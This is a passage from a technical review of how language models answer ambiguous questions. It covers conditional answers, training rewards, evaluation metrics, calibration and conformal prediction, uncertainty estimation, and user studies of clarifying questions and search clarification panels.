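A newer version of the paper tests whether writing the readings improves the answers. A model trained in the same way to give only answers had almost the same full coverage as the model that also wrote readings, with 61.8% against 61.0% on Abg-CoQA and 71.8% against 74.1% on Ambrosia. The CondAmbigQA study lacked a comparison like this one, and the result suggests that much of the benefit there came from asking for several answers. Writing the readings did reduce over-branching on Abg-CoQA, raising precision on clear questions from 35.0% to 40.7%. Users also still need the conditions to choose between the answers.

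Sampling several separate replies was a poor substitute for a single conditional answer. With a prompt that didn't mention ambiguity, ten samples from Qwen3 4B together included all the correct answers for only 18.7% of ambiguous questions on Abg-CoQA, and for none on Ambrosia. The separate replies mostly gave the same reading. In a single reply, each new reading can depend on the ones already written, which probably makes variety easier to learn.

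### Whether listing beats asking

Saparina and Lapata also compare IntentRL with ACT, a method from *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) that trains a model to choose between answering and asking. If the model makes the wrong choice, its reply becomes a negative example. If it correctly decides to ask, a simulated user responds, and the whole exchange becomes a positive or negative example depending on the final answer. On Abg-CoQA, the similarity between final and correct answers was 83.0% for IntentRL and 75.1% for ACT. Saparina and Lapata conclude that listing readings can be more effective than clarifying over several turns.

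This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion because ACT used Zephyr 7B, an older model than Qwen3, and trained on only 250 conversations, while IntentRL trained on thousands of questions. The choice of model clearly matters on this measure. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini Ultra scored 77.5% with ten example conversations in its prompt and no extra training, which is also better than ACT.

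The measure is also a problem because it compares the meaning of texts, and "Mike Comrie" may be fairly similar to "Luca" because both are names. Most of the test set is clear questions, so a model can get a high average over the whole set largely by answering those correctly. A list can also contain the right answer without the user choosing it.

The newer version of the paper has a better comparison, which uses the same base model in both set-ups. In the clarification set-up, one model wrote an open-ended question, a larger model wrote the replies that different users might give, and the first model answered each reply.

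| Method | Full coverage, Abg-CoQA | Full coverage, Ambrosia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B asks, with no list of readings | 36.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3 4B asks, using IntentRL's readings | 52.9% | 59.5% |
| IntentRL asks, using its own readings | 55.3% | 63.4% |
| IntentRL lists readings and answers | 61.0% | 74.1% |

Listing still does better than asking, though by a smaller margin than the table may suggest. None of the models had been trained to write clarifying questions. Asking also lost marks whenever the simulated users failed to produce a plausible reply, which wouldn't happen with a real user who knew what they meant. But real users may misunderstand a question or be unable to answer it.

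The more useful result, in the middle rows, is that IntentRL's readings greatly improved the questions. Training a model to find readings therefore helps even if the assistant then asks the user which one they meant. Saparina and Lapata suggest offering the readings as multiple-choice options and letting users type their own if none fits. They haven't tested which format real users prefer.

### One reward for every question

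Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, address a related problem in training models to search for answers. Many training sets list only one correct answer per question, so a model gets no credit for an answer that is right under another reading. They found the missing answers automatically:

1. Five search models each tried to answer 49,938 questions 16 times.
2. A filter removed answers that matched the listed one. It also discarded a model's attempts at a question if none of them had found the listed answer, since that model probably couldn't answer it.
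3. Four other language models checked whether the search results supported each remaining answer. An answer needed at least three votes, and people agreed with 96% of a sample of 100 that passed.
4. Another model grouped different wordings of the same answer.

This produced extra answers for 19% of the questions. The researchers then trained a model, also called A²Search, with a single reward for clear and ambiguous questions alike. Ignoring replies in the wrong format, it is 0.1 if no answer is correct, and otherwise

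reward = 1 − 0.4 × (1 − F1)

Extra answers therefore lower the reward even on ambiguous questions. For "What is his name?", naming only Mike Comrie would get 0.87 and naming both people would get 1. Naming both and adding three wrong answers would get 0.83, slightly less than naming Comrie alone. Saparina and Lapata's rule gives that reply full marks.

The larger version of the resulting model, with 7 billion parameters, gave only 1.51 answers per question on average. On four benchmarks whose questions require several steps, its average F1 was 48.4%, compared with 44.4% for a model trained on the same questions with only the original answers. On AmbigQA, the figures were 48.1% and 44.6%. The gains are modest but required no new human labels.

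Some of the extra answers don't need their own branch. For one question about where someone died, the listed answer was Constantinople and the added one was Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. Like "Rome" and "Italy" for the Colosseum, these belong in one sentence. A²Search also gives its answers without conditions, so it is more useful as a source of training data for conditional answers than as an example of how to write them.

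*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) takes a simpler approach. The prompt asks for a fixed number of different answers, and the reward counts how many are correct. A separate reward for avoiding repeats is added, which might have prevented some of IntentRL's duplicates. But if a question has only one correct answer, the model gets full credit as long as that answer appears anywhere in the list. This is useful for generating candidates for another step to check, but it gives the model no reason to stop at one answer when the question is clear.

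None of these rewards measures whether the conditions would help a user choose. A developer could measure this by adapting the idea of Zhang, Knox and Choi. A simulated user with one reading of the question in mind would see only the conditions and pick one, and the developer would reward the model if the answer given under that condition was right for that user. Vague conditions such as "the question is ambiguous" would then tend to earn low rewards, as would two conditions that described the same reading. The simulated user would have to be realistic, though, because a language model may easily understand a distinction that would confuse the person asking.

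## Scoring conditional answers: calibration and selective prediction

Recall and precision can serve as rewards during training. To compare finished assistants, a developer also needs a score for whole replies, and most existing scores assume that a reply contains one answer or none.

### Coverage and selective risk

In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough. Cole and colleagues describe this with a threshold τ. The system gives its highest-scoring answer if the score is above τ, and otherwise abstains. If it answers *A* out of *N* questions and gets *E* of those answers wrong, then

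coverage = A / N

selective risk = E / A

Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 18 wrong. Its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 20%. If a higher threshold removes 40 of those answers, including 13 wrong ones, coverage falls to 50% and risk to 10%.

It is easy to improve either risk or coverage by worsening the other. A system that always abstains makes no errors, so a low risk means little without the coverage. Cole and colleagues therefore report the largest share of questions a system can answer with at least 80% accuracy, taking its most confident answers first.

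### Three ways to count a conditional answer

Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions. It gives a single answer to 60 of them, and 48 of those answers are right for the user. It replies to the other 40 with three branches each, and in 36 cases one of the branches has the answer the user needed. The assistant's score depends on how the 40 branched replies count:

- **As abstention.** Coverage is 60%, and 12 of the 60 answers are wrong, so the risk is 20%.
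- **As correct if any branch is right.** Coverage is 100%, and 48 + 36 = 84 replies are right, so the error rate is 16%.
- **As one third of a correct answer if any branch is right.** The assistant earns 48 + 12 = 60 points out of 100, so the error rate is 40%.

A developer could improve each of these numbers while making the assistant worse. If branches count as abstention, nobody checks them, so the assistant can turn its 20 least certain single answers into lists of nonsense. If 10 of those answers were right, it is left with 38 right answers out of 40, and its risk falls to 5%.

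If an answer is scored as correct whenever any of its branches is correct, the assistant can lower its error rate by branching on every question. Suppose it gives three branches each time, and they include the right answer for 90 questions out of 100. The error rate falls to 10%, but people who asked a clear question have to read two needless branches.

With one-third credit, the best policy is never to branch. The most likely of three branches is right in at least a third of the cases where any of them is, so committing to it earns at least as much as branching. If committing would give the right answer to 20 of the 40 questions, the assistant earns 20 points for them instead of the 12 it would earn by branching.

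A score that penalizes replies for the trouble they cause the user is harder to game. The table uses the invented penalties from the earlier model, 10 for a wrong reply and 1 for each extra branch. The best result in each column is in bold.

| Assistant | Risk, branches as abstention | Error, any right branch counts | Error, one-third credit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 16% | 40% | **2.4** |
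| Replaces 20 uncertain answers with nonsense lists | **5%** | 26% | 50% | 3.8 |
| Gives three branches every time | No single answers | **10%** | 70% | 3.0 |
| Never branches | 32% | 32% | **32%** | 3.2 |

The original assistant scores best only when the score includes both errors and reading time, and only if the penalty for a wrong reply is below 20. At 20, branching every time does equally well, and above 20 it does better. A penalty that high is reasonable for questions about medicine doses, but a developer should choose the penalty before seeing the results.

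### What existing benchmarks count

The long-answer benchmark *ASQA* (2022) comes closest to testing whether branches are useful. Its questions have 3.4 different short answers on average, according to *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023), and its reference answers average 65 words. One of its scores only counts how many of the short answers appear anywhere in the reply.

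A more demanding score, Disambig-F1, checks whether a reader could recover the right answer for each reading. *PreWoMe* (2023) describes the procedure:

1. A separate question-answering model receives the assistant's reply as its only text.
2. It also receives a precise version of the question, such as "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?", and extracts a short answer from the reply.
3. A program measures how many words the extracted answer shares with the correct one.
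4. The process repeats for every listed reading, and the average is the score for that question.

The reply "Aileen Quinn, Alicia Morton and Quvenzhané Wallis have all played Annie" contains every name, so it gets full marks on the simple check. But the question-answering model can't tell from it which actress belongs to which film. If the model extracts the same name each time, Disambig-F1 is about a third. Adding the films gives the model the missing information, so Disambig-F1 depends on the conditions as well as the answers.

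*ASQA*'s overall score, DR, combines this with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the reply's wording matches a reference answer:

DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

A reply with a Disambig-F1 of 64 and a ROUGE-L of 36 has a DR of 48. *ASQA* reports that DR correlates well with human judgment. But DR has two weaknesses as a test of conditional answers. No precise question tests a branch that isn't in the reference, so over-branching lowers the score only through ROUGE-L. The question-answering model also receives the condition in full, whereas a person may not know whether they wanted the number of episodes with or without the OVA.

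*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts conditional answers as abstention. Its 20 datasets contain questions that a model should answer directly and more than 35,000 that it shouldn't, including questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Another language model judges whether each reply abstains. Under its instructions for ambiguous questions, a reply that acknowledges the ambiguity and then answers every reading counts as abstention.

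A reply that names all three actresses with their films would count as successful abstention. It would count even if all three names were wrong, because the judge is told to ignore accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues left out questions whose answer depends on the date, since these usually have several answers rather than none. They kept similar questions whose answer depends on the place, which seems inconsistent.

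*AbstentionBench* is still useful for finding models that commit to an answer when details are missing. Its main measure is recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained. Recall was almost perfect on one set of unanswerable questions but close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 did hardly any better than the smallest one.

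Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did worse than the models they were built from:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, the reasoning version | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, the reasoning version | 80% | 43% |

One test question asked how fast the top of a ladder was sliding down a wall, without giving the ladder's length or the speed of its base. The reasoning text from s1.1 repeatedly mentioned that the length was missing and tried several possible lengths, but the final reply was only "6√2", one of the multiple-choice options. When Kirichenko and colleagues allowed s1.1 more reasoning, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed the same or fell. They suspect that training had rewarded definite answers too strongly.

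Reasoning may not always have that effect. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, and all the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025. Instructing models in the system prompt to ask for clarification instead of guessing also raised recall, with little increase in needless abstention.

The recall figures are approximate because the judge agreed with human labels on only 88% of a sample. The judge's input also indicated whether each question should lead to abstention, which may have influenced its verdicts. The category for unclear intent includes strings of unrelated words, such as "doable computer circle forest", which are much easier to recognize as unclear than "Who played Annie?"

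*Why Don't You Know?* uses almost the opposite rule. For ambiguous questions written for the study, such as "When was that building constructed?", it counts a reply as correct if the reply asks for clarification, points out the ambiguity or declines to answer. A reply that both asks for clarification and gives a concrete answer counts as wrong. This rule suits a question about an unidentified building, which has far too many readings to list, but it would work poorly for "Who played Annie?"

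The same conditional answer can therefore get very different results:

| Benchmark | Result for a reply that names all three actresses with their films |
|---|---|
| *ASQA* | High Disambig-F1 if the question-answering model recovers every name |
| *AbstentionBench* | Successful abstention, whether or not the names are right |
| *Why Don't You Know?* | Probably a failure, because the reply gives concrete answers |

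On *AbstentionBench*, an assistant that gets better at giving conditional answers appears to abstain more, even though its users get more answers. Developers who train an assistant to answer this way should check how the benchmark counts conditional answers before comparing its scores with those of other models.

### Confidence in an answer and in a branch

An assistant is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Ambiguity limits how confident it can be in a single unconditional answer. If only one reading has that answer, the chance that it is right for the user is

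P(reading) × P(answer is correct, given the reading)

Suppose again that 60% of users who ask about *Annie* mean the 2014 film, 25% the 1982 film and 15% the 1999 version. Suppose also that the assistant gets each cast right 90% of the time. Its confidence in the unqualified answer "Quvenzhané Wallis" should be 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. But its confidence in "Quvenzhané Wallis in the 2014 film" can be 90%, because that statement doesn't depend on which film the user meant.

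Adding branches makes a reply more likely to contain the right answer for the user, but also more likely to contain a false statement.

| Films covered | Right answer for this user | At least one false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 54% | 10% |
| 2014 and 1982 | 76.5% | 19% |
| All three | 90% | 27% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent, so the figure for three branches is 1 − 0.9³. That figure would be 10% if the assistant's errors always occurred together and 30% if they never did.

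Which column matters more depends on how people use the reply. Someone who has just watched one film needs only one branch, so a mistake in the others does little harm. The 27% figure is more relevant for someone writing an article about all three films, who will use every branch.

Calibration tests can hide the difference between misreading a question and getting a fact wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 100 unconditional answers with 90% confidence, always for the most popular reading. If a test accepts an answer that is right under any reading, 90 pass and the assistant looks perfectly calibrated. If the test accepts only answers that are right under the reading the user meant, 54 pass, because the other 36 correct answers are for a different reading. The 90% confidence matched how often the assistant got the facts right, but it was far too high as an estimate of how often it correctly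 answered the user's intended question.

It makes sense to test two kinds of confidence separately for conditional answers. The developer can check how often each branch is right under its own condition, and how often the whole reply contains the answer the user needed. Both figures are 90% in this example, but omitting an interpretation of the question would lower only the second.

Shi and colleagues propose a different confidence score for a single answer. They multiply the share of the model's samples that give that answer by the estimated chance that the question is unambiguous. If 60% of the samples are "Wallis" and the chance that the question is unambiguous is 20%, the score is 0.12. A low score is a sensible reason to qualify the answer, but it isn't the probability that the user gets the right name, because a user who asks an ambiguous question may still mean the most popular reading.

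### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Conformal prediction is the formal theory of answers that are sets, developed by the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. It can turn almost any model's scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. A common version works as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%.
2. Collect *n* questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration questions.
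3. For each one, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means the correct answer looked unlikely.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. For a new question, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.88, the set for a new question includes every answer with a probability of at least 12%. With 90% accuracy for each film and the same split of users, the three actresses have probabilities of 54%, 22.5% and 13.5%, so the set includes all of them. If 90% of users meant the 2014 film, 7% the 1982 film and 3% the 1999 version, the set would include only Wallis.

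Conformal prediction resembles the earlier rule for branching, which also keeps every reading above a threshold. But it sets the threshold from the calibration data and the chosen error rate, while the branching rule sets it from the harm an error would do and the effort needed to read the answer.

The guarantee is

P(the correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, provided that shuffling the new question together with the calibration questions would make no statistical difference. A poor model can still meet the guarantee, but its sets will be large.

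The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Suppose three quarters of the questions are clear and the rest are ambiguous. A system whose sets contain the right answer for 98% of the clear questions and 66% of the ambiguous ones reaches 90% overall. Users with ambiguous questions most need branches, but their sets contain the right answer much less often than the overall 90%.

Applying the method to readings raises further problems, mainly because "the correct answer" has to mean the one the user wanted, which AmbigQA doesn't record. If any listed answer counts as correct during calibration, the guarantee is only that the set contains an answer to some reading, and a set with a single name could satisfy it.

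No threshold can add an answer the model never generates. The readings people intend can also change. After a new *Annie* film comes out, most questions about *Annie* may refer to it, and the old calibration data would then no longer represent them.

Even when conformal prediction's guarantee holds, it covers only a list of names, without the conditions under which each is correct. The set {Quinn, Wallis} could mean that there are two films, or that the assistant can't remember who was in one of them. Conformal prediction also doesn't guarantee that a user will pick the right item, so experiments that give people prediction sets are a separate source of evidence.

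A developer could get closer to a useful guarantee by recording what users meant, for instance when they rephrase a question. Conformal prediction could then produce a set of readings instead of a set of answers. If the set misses the intended reading at most 10% of the time, and the assistant gets the facts wrong for that reading at most 10% of the time, the reply will include a correct answer to the intended question at least 80% of the time. Conformal prediction would provide the limit on missed readings, but the limit on factual errors would need a separate test. People who rephrase a question may differ from those who accept a wrong answer without noticing, so the calibration data could be unrepresentative.

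### Early results with selective answers

In 2023, Cole and colleagues ran one of the first careful studies of selective prediction on ambiguous questions. They compared several ways to measure the confidence of PaLM, a very old Google language model. One was likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Two others used ten sampled answers. Repetition is the share of samples that match the model's main answer, and diversity is based on how many different answers appear among them.

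For ambiguous questions, the model first wrote a precise version of the question and then answered it. Cole and colleagues scored the answer in two ways. Under loose scoring, an answer counted as correct if it was right under any listed reading. Under strict scoring, it had to be right under the listed reading closest to the one the model had written.

The table gives the share of questions each method could cover at 80% accuracy.

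| Confidence measure | Unambiguous questions | AmbigQA, loose | AmbigQA, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44.2% | 17.4% | 12.4% |
| Diversity | 44.8% | 16.1% | 13.0% |
| Repetition | 45.4% | 26.2% | 20.6% |

The choice of measure hardly mattered for unambiguous questions, but repetition was clearly best for ambiguous ones. Its advantage was larger for a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions. On AmbigQA with loose scoring, that version covered 52.9% of questions using repetition and 27.3% using likelihood. Repetition may not be best everywhere, since *Selectively Answering Visual Questions* (2024) found no clearly best measure for models that answer questions about images.

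Strict scoring suits conditional answers better than loose scoring, because each branch has to match its condition. The gap between the two was especially large on questions whose answer depends on time, where coverage with repetition fell from 13.5% under loose scoring to 2.4% under strict scoring. The model must often have given an answer that was right for a different date than the one it wrote.

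But even strict scoring doesn't compare the answer with what the user wanted. If PaLM wrote "Who played Annie in the 2014 film?" and answered "Quvenzhané Wallis", the answer would pass, even if the user meant the 1982 film.

### Why uncertainty estimates fail under ambiguity

Newer studies have tested many more ways of estimating uncertainty, and the estimates become much less reliable once a question has several acceptable answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why. They divide a model's total uncertainty into two parts:

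cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

Here *p* is the model's probability distribution over the answers, and *p** is the correct distribution. The entropy H(p*) measures the variation in answers that comes from the question itself. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *p* is from *p**, so it represents missing knowledge.

If a question has one right answer, H(p*) is zero, so a model that spreads its probability over several answers must lack some knowledge. The same spread may be exactly correct if the question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation based only on *p* can tell these cases apart.

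They tested this with questions such as "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?", for which both Elsa and Anna are right. They estimated how probability should be divided among the right answers from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia, which is only a rough guide. On ordinary trivia questions, a standard method based on the variety of sampled answers correctly identified which of two questions the model knew less about 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. On their two sets of questions with several right answers, it did so only 52% to 67% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

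Tomov and colleagues deliberately set aside ambiguity that a clarification could resolve, so their questions weren't underspecified. Their proof still applies to methods that use only the answers to the original question. Telling ambiguity from missing knowledge takes extra information, such as the model's answers to clarified versions of the question.

The *Why Don't You Know?* study compared both kinds of question directly. It rewrote questions with several right answers into 539 sets of three: a clear question with only one right answer, a question that accepts any of several answers, and a copy of the clear question that lacks a necessary detail. It then tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1.

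Uncertainty scores rose when a question had several acceptable answers, even if the model's answer was correct. With *N* equally likely right answers, each gets a probability of only 1/*N*, which looks like doubt. Missing details caused the opposite problem. The models usually picked one reading of the question and answered it consistently. Their uncertainty scores on these questions were lower than on questions they got wrong, so the ambiguity was hard to detect.

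The researchers measured the effect with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if a measure removes the worst answers first and 0 if it does no better than chance. Semantic entropy, which measures the variety of sampled answers, scored 0.589 on the clear questions and 0.444 when the test also included questions with a missing detail. With the same change, the score for asking the model to state its own confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.422.

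The prompt made models more likely to commit to one interpretation. It told them to give only a short, one-sentence answer without explanations, which left little room to answer conditionally or ask for clarification. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, and the highest rate for any model was 3.5%. These rates don't show how often the same models would ask in an ordinary chat, but the uncertainty scores are still evidence of how confident a model can look after committing.

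In partial contrast, *MAQA* (2024) found that ambiguous questions from AmbigQA reduced the quality of uncertainty estimates much less than questions that ask for several answers. The paper suggests this is because most of the ambiguous questions still call for a single answer. The smaller drop isn't necessarily better for users, because if a model consistently answers one reading and the test counts that answer as correct, the estimate looks accurate even when many users meant something else.

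One possible improvement is to estimate ambiguity separately. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that a high uncertainty score was a good warning of errors on clear questions but a weak one on ambiguous questions. They trained one small error predictor for each kind of question and combined them:

predicted error = (1 − â) × clear-question predictor + â × ambiguous-question predictor

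Here â is the estimated chance that the question is ambiguous. If â is 80%, the ambiguous-question predictor gets four times as much weight as the other. Adding information about ambiguity improved the prediction rejection ratio by more than 0.10 for some measures.

The method predicts only some of the errors that matter for conditional answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared each answer with every valid answer and kept the best match, so giving the right name for the wrong film didn't count as an error. The method also needs estimates of ambiguity. On AmbigQA, individual uncertainty measures detected ambiguity with an AUROC of only about 0.54. Detection from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.71 to 0.73, but this requires access to the model's internals.

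### Which confident errors branching can remove

Committing to the 2014 film in the *Annie* example gives 46% of users the wrong answer. Of all users, 40% meant another version, and 6% meant the 2014 film but the assistant got the cast wrong. Including all three branches eliminates the errors from choosing the wrong film, leaving a 10% error rate from wrong facts.

Wrong facts therefore affect more users, even though the assistant's knowledge hasn't changed. When the assistant answered for only one film, a mistake about the 1982 cast made no difference, because people who meant the 1982 film got the wrong name anyway. Now they read the branch for their film, which may contain a confident mistake. Conditional answers are still a large improvement overall, but they make the accuracy of the less popular branches more important.

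Branching can't correct a fact that is wrong under its own condition. If the assistant names the wrong actress for the 1999 television version, adding "in the 1999 television version" only makes the mistake more specific. Hedging that branch helps if the assistant's samples disagree, but not if they all give the same wrong name. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current uncertainty quantification methods miss such consistent errors because they measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are true. Catching these errors requires an outside source, such as a cast list.

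A conditional answer can also repeat a false premise in every branch. *AbstentionBench* includes the question "When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*?", which has no right answer under any reading because Mark Twain wrote the book. A reply that gave separate dates for the British and American editions would look more careful but repeat the mistake.

Readings the assistant hasn't found also remain a problem. If 10% of users asking about *Annie* mean the Broadway production and the reply covers only the three screen versions, at most 90% can find their reading. If the facts are right 90% of the time, at most 81% get the right answer. The Broadway users may notice that their version is missing if every branch names its film.

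For this reason, a test should record why a conditional answer failed. In the example with 100 questions, 4 of the 40 branched replies didn't contain the answer the user needed. If those replies left out the user's reading, the developer should work on detection. If they included the reading but answered it incorrectly, the assistant needs better facts, and more branches would only give it more chances to be wrong.

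## How people read hedged and branched answers

The most useful experiment on conditional answers would give some people a conditional answer and others a single answer to the same ambiguous question, then check which answer each person took away. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Recent tests of how assistants handle ambiguity often use simulated users, as Dutta and colleagues did, so most of what is known about real readers comes from studies of other topics.

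The study most closely related to conditional answers asked people whether they would rather get a list of answers or a clarifying question. Less direct evidence comes from studies in which people answered clarifying questions, chose between options in a search engine, or read AI answers that contradicted each other. The largest body of careful work is about hedges, which resemble conditional answers least.

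### Whether people would rather have a list or a question

*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) reports a preference test on 100 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. For each question, three crowdworkers chose between a list of answers to every reading and a clarifying question followed by the answer that fitted. They could also rate the two as equal. A majority preferred the clarifying question for 59 questions and the list for 33. The other 8 had no majority.

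The workers were divided on 72 of the 100 questions. All three preferred the clarifying question in 23 cases and the list in 5. Those who wanted a clarifying question called it concise, interactive and easy to use, while those who wanted the list found it clearer and more specific. These results fit Saparina and Lapata's argument that no single format is best for all users.

The list had unanimous support only for questions with two or three readings. This makes sense, since more readings mean more text, but five questions are too few to establish a cut-off. More surprisingly, support for being asked was about as high for questions with two readings as for questions with more than five. In the earlier cost model, asking is better than listing only when a question has at least five equally likely readings, so that model may overestimate how much people mind being asked.

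Still, the workers were judging descriptions of two exchanges. They hadn't typed the questions, had no particular reading in mind, and didn't have to wait for a second reply. They were also told the answer would fit their intention, which assistants of the time couldn't reliably achieve. In another part of the study, an early version of ChatGPT received an ambiguous question, a clarifying question that people had checked and corrected, and a simulated user's choice. Its reply contained a correct answer only about half the time. Current models are surely much better, but users can still misunderstand a clarifying question or choose the wrong option.

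The list was also longer than a conditional answer needs to be, because it gave a full rewritten question for every reading. The clarifying questions were short. For "Who is Catch Me If You Can based on?", the dataset's clarifying question is "Which version: the 2002 film, the book, or the musical?" A user has to read all three options in that question, and a short conditional answer would only add a name to each. The test didn't include short conditional answers, so the 59-to-33 result is evidence against long lists more than against conditional answers in general.

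### What people miss after a clarifying question

People may like clarifying questions partly because they make an assistant seem attentive, and that impression can affect how people treat the answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested this with 180 participants, about half of whom used AI tools every day. Each participant asked a chat assistant for help with three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation, and each request included three firm requirements. One of the three replies met all the requirements. The other two each broke one, for instance by scheduling the lock's installation in two weeks when the request allowed only one week.

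Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. The other half got the reply straight away.

| | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a reply with an error unchanged | 39% | 52% |
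| Pointed out the error | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. Participants who answered clarifying questions were also more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better, though they didn't report trusting it more.

Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because replies that followed clarifying questions matched the participants' stated preferences. The other group got replies based on randomly chosen preferences, so they had more reason to ask for changes. But the errors had nothing to do with preferences, and matching someone's preferences doesn't make a reply useful if the lock arrives a week late.

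Participants were least likely to catch errors on topics the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of these replies and pointed out the error in 23%. When no clarifying question had covered the part with the error, they accepted 43% and pointed out the error in 37%. Perhaps they assumed the assistant had taken special care over anything it asked about.

No group in this experiment received a conditional answer. Users might stay more alert with one, because it shows the other readings and involves no exchange that could make them feel understood. But a neat set of branches could also look thorough and make people less careful. The study is therefore better evidence about the hidden drawback of asking than about the benefits of branching. The effect is also probably smaller for short factual questions, because someone who asks who played Annie doesn't have three requirements to check.

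Tests with simulated users would probably miss this effect, because a simulated user that compares every reply with fixed preferences is unlikely to become less careful after a pleasant exchange.

### Choosing between options in a search engine

Search engines have much more data on how people choose between readings. For some searches, Microsoft's Bing showed a clarifying question above the results with two to five short options, and clicking one started a new search. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues analysed more than 74 million displays of these panels in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020).

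In 7.30% of the interactions with a panel, people clicked on more than one option. Zamani and colleagues think many of these users wanted to explore. Such users might appreciate a conditional answer, since it gives them several answers without several clicks. But some may have clicked a second option only because the first led to poor results. The figure also doesn't show that the other 93% wanted only one answer. It leaves out people who ignored the panel, some of whom may have found several readings covered in the ordinary search results.

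The clicks were often very uneven. When people were asked which version of Windows they were looking for, Windows 10 got more than ten times as many clicks as the other versions. Zamani and colleagues suggest that people in such cases have one reading in mind and notice the ambiguity only after searching. This supports putting the most likely answer first and mentioning the alternatives briefly.

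People clicked the panel less often when the words in a search had several meanings (0.70 times the average rate) than when the search had one clear subject with several aspects (1.52 times). The top results probably already covered the most common meaning of an ambiguous search, so most users could ignore the panel. Searches phrased as full questions, which are closer to what people type into a chat assistant, had a click rate of 1.58 times the average.

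Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used the panel than in Bing searches overall. Zamani and colleagues inferred dissatisfaction from signs such as people returning quickly from a result or rewording their search. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because Bing didn't show a panel for every search.

Panels with three, four or five options got slightly more clicks than panels with two. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined satisfaction ratings instead of clicks in two Bing datasets. In one, the share of panels rated "good" rose from 65% with two options to 75% with three, 84% with four and 85% with five. In the other, panels with three options did best, and panels with two again did worst.

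These results seem to conflict with the preference test, where lists had unanimous support only up to three readings. The difference is probably due to how much people had to read. Each option in a search panel is a few words long, so people can take in all five at a glance. Five rewritten questions with their answers take much longer to read. If so, a conditional answer with five branches could work well for names and dates but badly for explanations.

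Even a list that people find useful may be incomplete. Trained annotators reviewed the panels for 2,000 searches and rated only 6.4% of them "good" overall and most of the rest "fair", mainly because they could usually think of a meaning the panel didn't cover. Someone using Bing could scroll down to the ordinary results, but a chat user who gets only a conditional answer would have to ask again.

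### Reading several answers at once

The search studies showed people options before any answers, whereas *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) gave people several complete answers to the same question, some of which contradicted each other. The 252 participants read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer was the United Kingdom, and the wrong passages said Germany. Participants then answered three questions about the topic without searching for more information.

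When all the passages agreed, 54 of the 57 participants whose initial guess was different changed their answer to match. When the passages disagreed two to one, 38 of 54 participants switched to the majority answer. Contradictions therefore made people somewhat more willing to keep their own view.

Many participants still treated the passages as votes. One was confident in Germany because two of the three passages named it. Of the 16 people who started with the right answer and then saw two wrong passages and one right one, 11 switched to the wrong answer.

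This habit would be harmful if people applied it to conditional answers. Suppose someone asks when a show started, and the answer lists the American, Canadian and British versions separately, with the same date for the first two. They may skim past the countries and settle on the date that appears twice, even if they wanted the British version. Merging branches with the same answer, as recommended earlier, would also remove this repetition.

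Contradictions lowered people's opinion of the AI. One participant said, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." A conditional answer shouldn't cause this reaction, because its branches don't contradict each other. "Aileen Quinn in the 1982 film" and "Quvenzhané Wallis in the 2014 film" are both true. But the reader has to notice the conditions to see that. A reply that begins "It was either Aileen Quinn or Quvenzhané Wallis" and doesn't mention the films until two sentences later could easily look like indecision.

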